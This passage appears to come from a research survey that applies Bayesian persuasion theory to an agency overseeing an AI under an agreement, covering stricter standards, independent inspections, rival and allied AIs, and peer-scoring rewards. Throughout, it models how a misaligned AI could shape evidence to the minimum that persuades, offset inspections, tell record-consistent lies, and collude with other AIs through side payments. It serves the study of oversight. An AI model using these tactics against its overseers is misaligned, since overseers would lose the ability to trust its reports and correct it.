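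That calculation assumes the opportunities in the record resemble the ones to come. Suppose violations were worth at most 0.3 to the AI during the first 200 periods, and then the agency gives it control of a system that raises g above 1. Up to that point, an AI that values the agreement and one that only fears suspension would have the same clean record, because a monitor that catches at least 30 percent of violations makes both comply. The record is good evidence that this monitor deters small violations, but it includes no opportunities for large ones.

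Rewarding a long record of compliance with less monitoring can also remove an AI's reason to comply. Ely and colleagues study a worker who stops working once he learns that the signal his effort was meant to produce has arrived. Similarly, an AI that had complied only to earn permanent clearance would have no further reason to comply once an agency told it that its record had earned that clearance.

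## What the human side can do to learn more

Under the AI's best design, an "all clear" leaves the agency's belief at exactly 0.9, so the agency gains nothing from the evidence. It would learn more if it could credibly refuse to continue at 0.9, or if it had evidence that the AI couldn't cancel out.

### A stricter standard than the stakes require

Suppose the agency binds itself, before the AI designs the evidence, to continue only if its posterior is at least s. The AI still clears every compliant AI, but it adds violators only until the posterior falls to s. The agency then continues with probability 0.6/s and expects 10s − 9 each time, so its payoff is

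(0.6/s) × (10s − 9) = 6 − 5.4/s

| Promised standard | Violators cleared | AI's payoff | Agency's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16.7% | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 7.9% | 0.632 | 0.316 |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | 0.606 | 0.545 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agency gains because the standard it promises is stricter than the one its stakes justify. If its stakes justified a standard of 0.99, it would still gain nothing.

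The AI gives up little by meeting a strict standard, and it gets nothing if it refuses. Kamenica and Gentzkow state the general result in a footnote. If one action is worst for the sender in every state and both sides can commit, full disclosure is an equilibrium, because the receiver can threaten to take that action whenever she has any doubt. A judge who could bind herself to acquit unless she was certain would get every verdict right.

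The threat also requires the AI to commit, because no rule for responding to the AI's cheap talk would help the agency. In other signalling problems, a receiver who can't commit to a response can limit what she sees instead. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2019) studies a decision-maker who deliberately blurs her own view of the sender's messages, so that he has less to fear from revealing something she could use against him. Under broad conditions, she does as well as if she had committed to a rule for responding to his messages.

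A strict standard backfires if nobody can meet it. Suppose the best possible monitor clears one violator in 100, so the posterior after an "all clear" is 0.993. An agency that demanded certainty would suspend every AI and get a payoff of zero, while one that required 0.99 would get 0.545. The agency may not know how good the best monitor is. If it thinks the highest achievable posterior is equally likely to be anything from 0.9 to 1, its best standard is about 0.95, and its expected payoff is only 0.16.

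Tampering also limits how high a posterior the agency can require. If the AI's reports are genuine 90 percent of the time, the posterior can't exceed 0.9375, even if the AI announces full disclosure. An agency that required 0.95 would suspend every AI. If it required 0.9375, its payoff would be 0.24, the same as if it had designed the monitor itself.

### When the agency might relent

Suppose the agency has demanded 0.95, and the AI's evidence leaves the agency's belief at 0.92. Continuing is worth 0.2 to the agency and suspending is worth 0, so it is tempted to break its promise to suspend. An AI that was certain the agency would give in would supply evidence that brings the belief just above 0.9, and the promise would gain the agency almost nothing.

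However, the AI has to be very confident that the agency will give in to take that risk. It gets 0.632 by meeting the standard. If it supplies evidence just above 0.9, it gets 0.667 if the agency gives in and nothing if it doesn't, so it defies the standard only if it thinks the agency will give in more than 94.7 percent of the time. An agency that would keep its promise one time in ten can therefore get evidence at 0.95. To get full disclosure, it would have to keep its promise slightly more often.

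An agency that already trusts the AI loses more by carrying out a threat to suspend it for staying silent. At a prior of 0.95, the agency would get 0.5 by continuing without evidence and could get 0.95 by demanding certainty. If the AI stayed silent anyway, the agency would lose 0.5 by suspending it. At a prior of 0.6 the agency loses nothing by carrying out the threat, because it would suspend a silent AI anyway.

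*Resisting persuasion*, by Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris, studies a receiver who resists by making the sender's preferred action costly to herself. They argue that a fixed cost can't improve her payoff but a random one can. In the running example, a fixed cost of 0.5 for continuing would raise the agency's threshold to 0.95. The AI would meet that threshold, but the cost would cancel the agency's whole gain.

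Now suppose that continuing lowers the agency's payoff by an extra 0.9 one time in ten, and that the agency learns whether this loss applies only after the AI has fixed the evidence. An "all clear" at 0.9 would persuade the agency nine times in ten, giving the AI an expected payoff of 0.6. An "all clear" at 0.99 would always persuade it, giving the AI 0.606. The AI therefore supplies the stronger evidence every time, and the agency's expected payoff is 0.49 after subtracting the loss.

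The agency could get the same effect without wasting anything by sending one case in ten to a reviewer with a binding standard of 0.99. The AI would then supply evidence that meets this standard in every case, and the agency's payoff would be 0.545. But if the AI could predict which cases would go to the strict reviewer, it would supply the better evidence only in those, and the payoff would fall to about 0.05. A superintelligence might also predict whether the agency would keep a promise, which would remove the uncertainty that makes a weak promise effective.

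Noise that garbles the report on its way to the agency doesn't help in the same way. Suppose one report in ten arrives reversed. The AI then deliberately clears only 6 percent of violators, which together with the errors brings the posterior after an "all clear" down to 0.9. Its payoff falls to 0.6, and the agency still gets nothing. *Noisy persuasion* (Tsakas and Tsakas, 2021) adds noise between the prosecutor and the judge, and finds that the prosecutor's payoff rises with the number of messages he can use, so he prefers to make communication more complicated.

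### A limit on how often the agency may continue

Limiting the number of favourable decisions can also draw out information. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) gives the example of a professor who has written strong letters for two graduates. When asked which is better, he says they are hard to compare and should both get an interview. When he hears that only one interview is available, he admits that one of them is a bit stronger.

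Su and colleagues prove that with two states and two actions, a tighter limit never hurts the receiver under certain conditions. Mainly, the sender must like each action at least as much when it fits the state as when it doesn't. The limit must also let the receiver act correctly if she learned the truth.

Suppose continuing is worth 1 to a compliant AI but only 0.9 to a violator, and the agency may continue in at most 60 percent of arrangements. The AI's old design would produce more all clears than this cap allows, so the agency would have to reject some at random, and the AI would get 0.594. Full disclosure gives the AI 0.6 because only compliant AIs continue. It therefore discloses everything, and the agency's payoff rises from 0 to 0.6. If continuing were worth the same to the AI whether or not it complied, as in the original payoffs, the AI would be indifferent between the two designs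 and might not change anything.

The quota works this well only if the agency knows what share of AIs comply. If 80 percent complied, a 60 percent quota would make the agency suspend a quarter of the compliant ones. For a single agreement, the quota would amount to a lottery. Su and colleagues also construct a three-state case in which a tighter limit leaves the receiver worse off.

### Evidence that the AI does not control

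Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that a little extra evidence would help the judge. This is true if the prosecutor's investigation stays the same, but if he knows that she will look further, he can choose a different investigation.

Suppose the agency has its own inspection, which never accuses a compliant AI but misses half of violations, so passing it doesn't prove compliance. If the AI kept its old design, the inspection would catch half of the violators who got an "all clear", and the agency's payoff would rise from 0 to 0.3.

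An AI that anticipates the inspection weakens its own evidence. The inspection misses half of violators, so finding nothing doubles the odds of compliance. The agency needs odds of 9 to 1, so the AI's evidence only has to raise them to 4.5 to 1, a posterior of 9/11, or about 0.82. The AI therefore clears one violator in three instead of one in six. The inspection catches half of these, so the agency continues with as many violators as before. The agency's payoff is zero, and the AI's is still 2/3.

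| Violations the inspection catches | Violators the AI's evidence clears | Agency's payoff if the AI keeps its old design | Agency's payoff if the AI adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 75% | 66.7% | 0.45 | 0 |
| 83.3% | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Once the inspection catches five violations in six, the AI is already providing no evidence, so it can't weaken its evidence further. Only improvements beyond that point help the agency learn more. A weaker inspection could still deter an AI that chooses whether to comply, but the agency learns nothing overall from it about an AI whose conduct is already settled.

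The result changes if the agency's check can confirm compliance. Suppose the check reveals whether the AI is compliant or violating half the time, and otherwise shows nothing. A blank result is equally likely for compliant and violating AIs, so it doesn't raise the agency's belief that the AI is compliant. The AI's evidence still has to raise that belief to 0.9 to persuade the agency after a blank, and the AI keeps its old design. The agency gets the full-disclosure payoff of 0.6 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.3.

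A check that proves compliance half the time and never catches a violator is also worth 0.3. A blank result from this check is bad news, so to keep the agency from suspending after one, the AI has to strengthen its own evidence until an "all clear" leaves a posterior of 0.947. That evidence clears only one violator in twelve. An agency that can run one imperfect check should therefore consider what a blank result would mean, because if it is reassuring, the AI can weaken its own evidence by the same amount.

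This advice is awkward to apply to many terms of an agreement. It is hard to prove that an AI never did something, so checks on prohibitions will often be the kind that the AI can offset. If the independent evidence came from another AI, the agency would also have to consider that AI's motives.

### The threat of looking further

An agency might pay for a check only when it wants to know more. In *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021), the receiver can buy extra information after she sees the sender's report. She chooses how much to buy, and the price depends on how much the information reduces her uncertainty.

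When the receiver can buy her own information, there is always an equilibrium in which she buys none. Evidence costs the sender nothing, so he can supply, without loss, whatever she would have bought. Her option to buy still constrains him, because he must avoid reports that would make her want to look further. He is never better off when her information gets cheaper.

In one version, the price is λ times the fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Applied to the running example, their formula shows that after an "all clear" the agency will continue without buying anything if its belief is at least

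(e^(9/λ) − 1) / (e^(9/λ) − e^(−1/λ))

The AI supplies exactly this posterior.

| λ | Price of a conclusive answer at a belief of 0.9 | Posterior the AI supplies | Agency's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information for sale | – | 0.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.25 | 0.939 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.63 | 0.965 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.996 | 0.58 |

When the agency's belief is 0.9, a conclusive answer is worth only 0.9 to it, so it would never acquire one with λ at 5 or 10. It would acquire a smaller amount of information, though, and the AI has to prevent that too. The agency therefore gains 0.41 from having the option to acquire information, even though it never uses it.

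Matysková and Montes prove that with two states and two actions, cheaper information never hurts a receiver of this kind, apart from some degenerate cases. The result depends on her ability to buy any amount of information. They cite work by Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier on a receiver who can buy only one test of fixed quality for a fixed fee. She may do better with a worse test, because the sender can exploit the fact that she has no other test to buy.

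A cheaper inspection can leave the agency worse off, as happens with the inspection that catches half of violations. If each inspection costs the agency 0.35, the AI prefers to prevent it by supplying a posterior of 0.922, and the agency gets a payoff of 0.14 without inspecting. If the fee falls to 0.1, preventing the inspection would require a posterior of 0.978, and the AI prefers to supply only 0.836 and let the agency inspect after every "all clear". The agency's payoff after the fee is then zero.

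Even flexible information can hurt the receiver when she has more than two actions. Matysková and Montes give an example in which both sides agree on the direction of the right action but not on its strength. The state is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the receiver chooses a whole number from −2 to 2. She would choose −2 or 2 if she knew the state, while the sender would prefer −1 or 1. He therefore tells her enough to get the direction mostly right but not enough to make her choose −2 or 2.

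If she can't buy information, he leaves her 87.5 percent sure of the direction. If λ is 15, an 87.5 percent belief would lead her to investigate and perhaps go to the extreme, so he leaves her only 84.4 percent sure. She never investigates, and she ends up knowing less than if she had been unable to investigate. He reveals everything only when information is cheap enough that he can't keep her from investigating.

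If an agency tends to react more severely to breaches than the AI thinks reasonable, giving the agency a modest ability to investigate might lead the AI to tell it less. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* similarly finds that outside information leads senders to reveal more in some settings and less in others.

### Limits on what the AI may find out or choose

An agency might instead restrict the information available to the AI. In *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion* (Ichihashi 2019), a third party such as a regulator caps how informative the sender's evidence can be, and the sender then chooses any evidence up to that cap. One motivating case is an online shop that could use customer data to help customers find suitable products or to manipulate them.

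In Ichihashi's first example, three states are equally likely and the receiver must decide whether to act. Acting is good for both sides in state 1 and bad for both in state 3. In state 2 it benefits the sender by 1 and costs the receiver 1. A fully informed sender recommends acting in states 1 and 2, which gives him an expected payoff of 2/3 and the receiver 0.

If the regulator lets the sender learn only whether the state is 1, he can't separate state 2 from state 3. Recommending action in both 2 and 3 would give him no net gain, so he recommends it only in state 1, and each side gets 1/3. Ichihashi proves that whenever a cap on the sender's information can help a receiver with two actions, the best cap gives the same result as if she were persuading the sender.

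A cap doesn't help the agency in the running example. Ichihashi shows that if the sender prefers the same action in every state, no cap changes the receiver's payoff. The AI wants the agency to continue whether or not the AI complied, so it would never make a mistake that better information could correct. A tight cap might prevent the AI from persuading the agency, but the agency would still gain nothing.

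A cap limits how informative the AI's evidence can be, but the agency needs more informative evidence. A short list of approved monitors would work better. If the AI could choose only between a perfect monitor and none, it would choose the perfect one, which gives it 0.6 instead of 0. It would still choose the perfect monitor if the list also included the one that clears 90 percent of compliant AIs and 10 percent of violators, which would give it only 0.58. Kamenica and Gentzkow make a related point about a seller who designs a product trial. If he can choose any trial, he can leave the buyer with no benefit from the purchase, but this wouldn't hold if he had to choose from a narrower family of trials.

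The list protects the agency only if the AI can't alter a monitor on it. An AI that controlled which logs reached a perfect monitor could turn it into the one that clears one violator in six. Restricting how the AI reports doesn't stop it from choosing what to report. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* considers an algorithm that may point to true facts about a case but can't restate or summarise them, and notes that a misaligned one could still deceive people by leaving out the most relevant facts.

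### Advice from an AI that might be a friend or a foe

The running example assumes that the agency knows what the AI wants. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a designer who doesn't know whether an AI shares their aims or wants the opposite, and who has to decide how much influence to give its advice. The model has no commitment, and the AI can lie about anything the designer can't check against past records.

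In one example, a risky medical treatment helps some patients and harms others. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth -1, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows from records what share of patients need the treatment. The designer gives the AI another patient attribute, such as a heartbeat pattern, asks how it relates to needing the treatment, and then treats the patients the AI's answer implies should be treated.

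Suppose 40 percent of patients need treatment, and the attribute splits all patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, an aligned AI reports this, and the designer gets 0.4. A misaligned AI could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the lie agrees with the records. The designer treats the whole larger group, none of whom need treatment, and loses 0.6.

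The designer can limit the damage by choosing an attribute that singles out few patients. Suppose only 25 percent need treatment and the attribute separates 1 percent of patients from the other 99. The AI can't persuade the designer to treat the 99 percent, because at least half of them would have to need treatment, and the records rule that out. A foe can therefore get at most 1 percent of patients wrongly treated, and a friend can identify at most 1 percent who need treatment.

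When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, singling out more patients with the attribute increases the possible gain and the possible loss at the same rate. A designer who weighs the best and worst cases by the probabilities that the AI is a friend or a foe should therefore use an attribute that singles out as many patients as need treatment if a friend is more likely, and give the AI no attribute if a foe is more likely.

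When the share needing treatment is between a third and two thirds, the AI has more room to lie because it can recommend either group, and there is also a middle option. If 40 percent need treatment, the three choices are as follows.

| Share of patients singled out | Best case | Worst case | Best choice when the chance of a foe is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
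| None | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

Fudenberg and Liang then also let the designer choose how conclusive the attribute can be. When at most a third of patients need treatment, a designer who sees an intermediate chance that the AI is a foe should look for attributes that can prove a patient needs treatment but can never prove that one doesn't. This limits how wrong a foe's recommendations can be, since every patient it recommends has some chance of needing the treatment. If 25 percent of patients need treatment, this approach is best when the chance of a foe is between 37.5 and 67 percent. The designer can thus get some value from an AI that is more likely than not to be a foe, but the value is small. At even odds, the expected payoff is about 0.02 per patient.

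The tradeoff is much worse at the agency's stakes. Suppose an AI adviser helps the agency choose which of many arrangements to continue, and only 30 percent of them are compliant. For each point the agency could gain from a friend, it could lose nine to a foe, so it should use the adviser only if it is more than 90 percent sure that the adviser is a friend.

Unlike many safeguards, this one doesn't require the AI to be ignorant. Both kinds of AI in the model know exactly how the attribute relates to the need for treatment, and the designer limits only how finely decisions can depend on their advice. But the model assumes every AI is either a complete friend or a complete foe, and it covers only one round of decisions. It also relies on trustworthy records of how often treatment has worked. An agency might have such records for routine decisions, but it would have none for its first agreement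 with a superintelligence.

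## Several AIs reporting on the same facts

An agency without reliable records of its own could ask a second AI to report on the first. How much more the agency learns depends on the second AI's objective and the evidence it can produce.

### A rival and an ally

In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Gentzkow and Kamenica extend their original model to several senders. The senders choose their evidence designs at the same time, before anyone knows the state, and the receiver sees every report. Each sender can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away.

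Suppose the AI under review uses its best one-sender design, so that an "all clear" leaves the agency's belief that the AI is compliant at exactly 0.9. A rival AI gets a payoff of 1 when the agency suspends and 0 when it continues. The rival adds its own test, which proves compliance for one compliant AI in 100 and otherwise shows nothing. When the test shows nothing, the agency's belief drops from 0.9 to 0.899 and it suspends. The agency now continues in 0.6 percent of arrangements instead of 66.7 percent.

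The AI under review could respond with stronger evidence, but then the rival could use a test that proves compliance more often. If an "all clear" leaves a posterior of 0.95, a test that proves compliance for slightly more than 53 percent of compliant AIs cuts the chance of continuing from 63 to 32 percent. The rival can respond this way as long as any violator gets an "all clear". The AI under review also gains from adding evidence whenever the agency would suspend while still in doubt. Unless the agency knows the state for certain, at least one of the two can gain by adding evidence, so full disclosure is the only stable outcome. The agency's payoff rises from 0 to 0.6, although the rival cares no more about the truth than the AI under review does.

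A companion paper by the same two economists, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), gives a general test for equilibrium when senders can run any experiment they like. An outcome is an equilibrium, meaning no sender gains by changing only its own design, exactly when every posterior belief lies where each sender's payoff curve touches its concave closure. For the AI under review, those beliefs are 0 and anything from 0.9 up. For the rival, they are 1 and anything below 0.9, so only 0 and 1 meet the condition for both.

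If an ally that also wants the agency to continue replaces the rival, both AIs have the same list, so the one-sender design is an equilibrium and the agency gets nothing. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because if one AI reveals everything, the other can't undo it. But both AIs prefer the one-sender design, which gives each of them 0.67 instead of 0.6. Adding more allies changes nothing. At a prior of 0.95, allies can all stay silent and leave the agency with 0.5, while a single rival would raise its payoff to 0.95.

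### What each AI must be able to reveal

The rival succeeds because it can run any test it likes on the AI under review. Gentzkow and Kamenica call a situation Blackwell-connected if each sender can always add enough evidence by itself to reach any more informative outcome that the senders could produce together. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that, whatever the senders want, collusion never gives the receiver more information than competition does.

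To prove one direction, suppose senders would reveal more if they colluded to maximise their total payoff than they do when they compete. At least one of them must then prefer the more informative outcome. If the situation is Blackwell-connected, that sender could have produced it alone, so the less informative outcome wasn't an equilibrium.

When the condition fails, competition can reduce information. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two companies each sell a drug that works well for a given patient with probability 0.2. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more than 50 percent likely to work well. Each company can reveal whether its drug works well for each patient, or reveal nothing. If both stay silent, each sells to 25 percent of patients, and if both reveal, each sells to 34 percent. But a company that reveals alone sells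 to 20 percent while its silent competitor sells to 40 percent. So both stay silent, although both would reveal if they could make a binding deal.

Two AIs that compete for the same job, and can each report only on their own conduct, could be in this position, though the outcome depends on the details. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020), similar senders compete for one receiver, and each discloses information about its own proposal. Each sender discloses more as the number of competitors grows, but disclosure becomes full only in the limit of infinitely many competitors.

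For the agency, the condition means that the rival must have access to the AI under review and be able to interpret what it finds. If the rival can't see the logs, it can't disclose what they contain, and the agency again depends on one sender. Each AI may also see a different part of the facts, a case that *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) studies.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the senders move at the same time and that none can drown out the others with useless messages. If the senders take turns, one may withhold evidence it would like the receiver to have, because disclosing it would provoke others to reveal more. The second assumption would fail if an AI could hide a rival's proof among millions of pages and the agency's reviewers had to read them all.

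The rival doesn't have to reveal everything about the state. Opposed AIs have no reason to tell the agency whether a breach was minor or serious if the agency would suspend either way. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) prove that opposed senders reveal the whole state in every equilibrium if their payoffs meet a technical condition. According to Collina and colleagues, that condition can hold with a standard receiver only if her best action is different in every state.

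### Many AIs, each misaligned in its own way

Collina and colleagues consider AIs whose interests only partly conflict. In their example, a doctor consults several medical AIs, each of which aims for good patient treatment but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If every relevant company sponsors an AI, one AI's bias toward a drug offsets the others' bias against it, so the average of the AIs' goals is the doctor's own.

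In general, they suppose that some weighted mix of the AIs' payoffs comes close to the human's payoff. Let u(a, y) be the human's payoff from action a in state y and Uᵢ(a, y) that of AI number i, all on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that for every action and state

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The error ε measures how far the best mix is from the human's goals. No single AI has to be close to them.

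Each AI commits to a rule for how it will respond in conversation. The human sees all the rules, talks with every AI privately and then takes the action that looks best. The AIs' rules form a Nash equilibrium. Collina and colleagues prove that if a perfectly aligned AI could lead the human to her best action, then in every equilibrium her expected payoff is at least what she would get with that AI, minus 2ε.

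The proof considers what would happen if one AI switched to the rule an aligned AI would use. The human would learn her best action whichever AI switched, so the result would be the same in each case. In equilibrium, no AI gains from switching, so the weighted mix of their payoffs wouldn't rise either. That mix is within ε of the human's payoff both before and after the switch, so the switch could raise her payoff by at most 2ε.

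They prove two variations. In one, the human reports her honest estimates during the conversation and is more likely to choose better actions, but doesn't always choose the best one. The guarantee then has extra error terms for her mistakes, and it requires that her knowledge and the AIs' largely overlap. In the other, she evaluates all the AIs and uses only the one that serves her best. This gives the same 2ε guarantee without assuming that an aligned AI could teach her the best action. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, also study a receiver who hears only one sender, and find that two senders are enough for full information. Collina and colleagues point out that this result relies on the senders' uncertainty about one another's goals and on some chance that a sender is perfectly aligned.

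Hearing from several biased sources doesn't guarantee full information if the sources ignore one another. In a courtroom example from Collina and colleagues, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each design evidence as if the other didn't exist. The probability of guilt is 2/3, so the prosecutor can win by revealing nothing, and the judge sees only the defence lawyer's partial evidence. The judge's payoff is the sum of the two lawyers' payoffs, yet she gets only 5/3, compared with 2 under full disclosure.

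Their experiments test the condition on the mix of goals. In one, GPT-4.1 mini scored 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt that stood in for the human. The researchers then reworded the prompt 100 times to stand in for 100 imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted mix had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single AI. With film ratings, where the target was the average rating by real viewers, the reduction was over 70 percent. The weights matter, since simple averaging did worse than the best single AI on the films, and the researchers had to fit the weights using the human scores.

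This evidence for the condition is limited because the 100 AIs were one model under different prompts, and because squared error is an average, while the theorem needs the mix to be close for every action and state. A second experiment computed equilibria in small games with up to six AIs. The human always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually gained significantly when a second AI was added.

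### When every AI wants to look compliant

The running example fails the condition badly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agency's payoff is 1 for continuing with a compliant AI, 0 for continuing with a violator and 0.9 for suspending. An AI that only wants the agency to continue values continuing equally in both states, and so does any mix of such AIs. The mix assigns one number to two outcomes that the agency values at 1 and 0, so it is off by at least 0.5 on one of them. That makes ε at least 0.5, so subtracting 2ε removes the whole scale, and the guarantee is empty however many AIs there are.

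Adding a rival that always wants suspension doesn't make the condition hold, because the rival's payoff doesn't depend on the state either. But full disclosure is the only stable outcome with this rival, so the condition is sufficient for a good result but not necessary.

Suppose instead that whenever the agency continues, one AI's payoff is the agency's payoff plus 20 and another's is the agency's payoff minus 20. One always wants the agency to continue and the other always wants it to suspend, but the average of their payoffs equals the agency's payoff. The theorem then guarantees the agency the full 0.6.

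Collina and colleagues also describe how the condition could arise by accident. If developers aim at the human's goals and miss in independent, random directions, the errors cancel in the average. Guaranteeing the agency half of the 0.6 requires an ε of 0.015, and the paper's formula calls for more than 11,000 independently trained AIs to reach that with 95 percent confidence. The number is large because the agency's possible gain is small compared with its possible loss, though fewer AIs might be enough in practice.

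The agency has an easier option if the AIs want to be chosen. Suppose two allies both want the agency to continue, but it will rely on only one of them. Being chosen is worth an extra 0.1 to each. If both offer evidence with a posterior of 0.9, the AI not chosen can offer 0.91 instead. This lowers its payoff from continuing from 0.667 to 0.659 but gains it the 0.1. The other then offers slightly more, and this continues until both disclose everything. Any extra payoff for being chosen has the same effect, however small. In Collina and colleagues' model, the AIs care only about what the human does, so allies have no reason to disclose more than each other. They contrast this with AI debate, a proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in which each AI wants only to win the human's verdict.

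### Rewarding AIs for checking each other

Humans may also be able to set the AIs' rewards, as developers do in training. Bergemann and colleagues give three examples of how one AI could then discipline another.

In one example, two AIs each get a clue about whether a project is safe. The project is safe half the time, and then both clues are good. When it is unsafe, one AI, picked at random, gets a bad clue. The humans want both AIs to go ahead only if the project is safe, but each AI prefers to go ahead regardless. The humans score each AI's report by how well it predicts the other AI's report.

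| | Other AI reports a good clue | Other AI reports a bad clue |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports a good clue | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| AI reports a bad clue | 1 | −1 |

Suppose each AI expects the other to be honest. An AI with a good clue thinks the other also has a good clue with probability 2/3, so its expected score is 5/9 for telling the truth and 1/3 for lying. An AI with a bad clue knows that the other's is good, so it scores 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for lying. Telling the truth therefore scores 2/9 more in both cases, and the humans can multiply the scores until this difference outweighs anything an AI could gain by lying. They also cancel the AI's preference for going ahead and impose an unlimited penalty for disobeying.

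Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works for any behaviour the AIs can carry out, as long as AIs in different situations hold different beliefs about one another. They cite experiments by Qiu and others in which scores of this kind recovered most of the accuracy that a language model had lost when it was trained to deceive. But honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium in the example. If one AI always reports a bad clue and the other always reports a good one, neither gains by changing its report, and no project ever goes ahead.

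Coupled rewards make one AI's reward depend on what the other does. As in the sandbagging example, the humans want the action θ, and each AI wants to miss it by its own bias. The humans know that the biases point in opposite directions and how to calculate the size of one from the other. In the simplest case, the biases are equal and opposite, and the humans penalize the squared gap between the two actions. With biases of 0.2 and −0.2 and a penalty of 4.5 times the squared gap, each AI misses θ by 0.02 instead of 0.2. A larger penalty can bring both actions as close to θ as the humans like. Bergemann and colleagues leave open what to do when the biases aren't linked in a known way.

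In the third example, a weak monitor regulates a stronger system. The monitor can't tell which action is right, but it can detect the stronger system's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning. Suppose the monitor has its own bias and wants actions 0.1 too high, while the stronger system's bias is either 0.3 or 0. Bergemann and colleagues' formulas give the humans' average loss for three degrees of control.

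| What the monitor may do | Stronger system has bias 0.3 | Stronger system has no bias |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the system or impose a fixed action | 0.090 | 0 |
| Limit which actions the system may take | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Set the system's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets the rewards can remove the stronger system's bias completely, but it introduces its own. The humans should therefore let the monitor set the rewards only if the stronger system is biased more than 12 percent of the time. If it is biased less than 9 percent of the time, simple approval is best.

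The humans can do better by letting the monitor choose only from a menu of reward schedules, each designed to cancel one particular bias. A monitor that wants actions 0.1 too high would like to understate the stronger system's bias by 0.1. To deter this, the schedules also reward an extreme action, which the stronger system takes only if the monitor has misstated the stronger system's bias. Here it would take that action 10 percent of the time, and the monitor would lose more from this than it gained. The monitor therefore reports the bias accurately, the stronger system takes the right action, and the humans need to know only a limit on the monitor's own bias. The drawback is that honest mistakes also lead to the extreme action. If the monitor underestimates the bias by 0.05, the stronger system takes the extreme action 5 percent of the time.

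All three examples assume that humans control rewards that the AIs want. That is plausible in training but much less so for a deployed superintelligence.

### Computation and laboratory evidence

Most of these results describe equilibria, which real senders might not reach. Collina and colleagues report that Hossain, Wang and colleagues, in a 2024 paper on multi-sender persuasion, proved that finding an equilibrium among the senders and finding the receiver's best response are both computationally hard in the worst case. The 2024 paper also presents neural networks that search for approximate equilibria, and it covers senders who can disclose everything as a group but not individually. If these senders can send enough different messages, they can encode the evidence so that the receiver still learns everything when any one of them deviates. This protects her against one dishonest AI but not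 against several working together.

The agency's difficulty is more worrying. With several senders, it has to work out what each combination of reports implies, including how the AIs' errors are related, rather than interpret a single report. The guarantees assume that it does this correctly.

Laboratory evidence suggests that competition between senders helps receivers, though less than theory predicts. *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021) compares a single sender with two competing senders who reveal information publicly, one after the other. The two senders together revealed more than the single sender, and receivers earned more. The first sender used noisy evidence less often, and the second tended to match the first. Even so, the two did not reveal all the information. The paper attributes the gap to mistakes, using a model in which people make costly mistakes less often.

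### Collusion, common training and shared errors

AIs collude when they coordinate on an aim that they hide from the agency. A rival's usefulness then depends on whether the other AI can compensate it for staying silent. If continuing is worth 1 to the AI under review and suspension is worth 1 to the rival, whatever one gains the other loses, so no deal can benefit both. But if suspension is worth only 0.5 to the rival, the AI gets 0.6 and the rival 0.2 under full disclosure. If the rival stays silent, the AI gets 0.667 and the rival 0.167. The AI could then transfer 0.05 to the rival and both would be better off than under full disclosure, while the agency's payoff would fall from 0.6 to zero.

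Collina and colleagues' theorem rules out gains only for an AI that deviates alone. If the AIs collude, the outcome depends on their bargaining power. The two AIs whose payoffs differ from the agency's by plus and minus 20 would disclose everything if they maximised their total payoff, because that total is twice the agency's payoff. If the AI that favours continuing had three times the other's influence over their joint plan, the pair would prefer to continue even with violators, and the agency would get nothing.

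Peer scoring gives the AIs a reason to collude. If both always report a good clue, each scores 7/9, compared with an average of 2/3 for honest reporting, and every unsafe project goes ahead. Under coupled rewards, two colluding AIs with equal influence would choose actions even closer to θ, because that reduces their joint penalty. If one had three times the other's influence, both would overshoot by about 0.1. The monitor's menu fails if the stronger system promises never to take the extreme action, because only the threat of that action deters the monitor from understating its bias.

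*Colosseum* (2026) proposes to detect collusion among AI agents by measuring how much worse the group does on its official objective than the same agents do when they don't collude. An agency could use this method only if it had seen the AIs work without colluding, which would be impossible if they had colluded from the start.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) warns that collusion is easier among agents that are alike, interact repeatedly and share objectives, and that agents built on the same model are more likely to coordinate without communicating. It recommends using models from different developers, shuffling which agents work together and regularly bringing in new ones. Even without collusion, similar training or shared errors can weaken each result.

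| Method | If training gives the AIs the same goals | If the AIs make the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| A rival AI | The rival becomes an ally, and the agency's payoff can fall to 0 | If both miss a share m of violations, the agency gets at most 0.6 − 3.6m |
| A mix of misaligned AIs | A bias that all of them share remains in every mix | An aligned AI with the same blind spot would do no better, so the theorem guarantees less |
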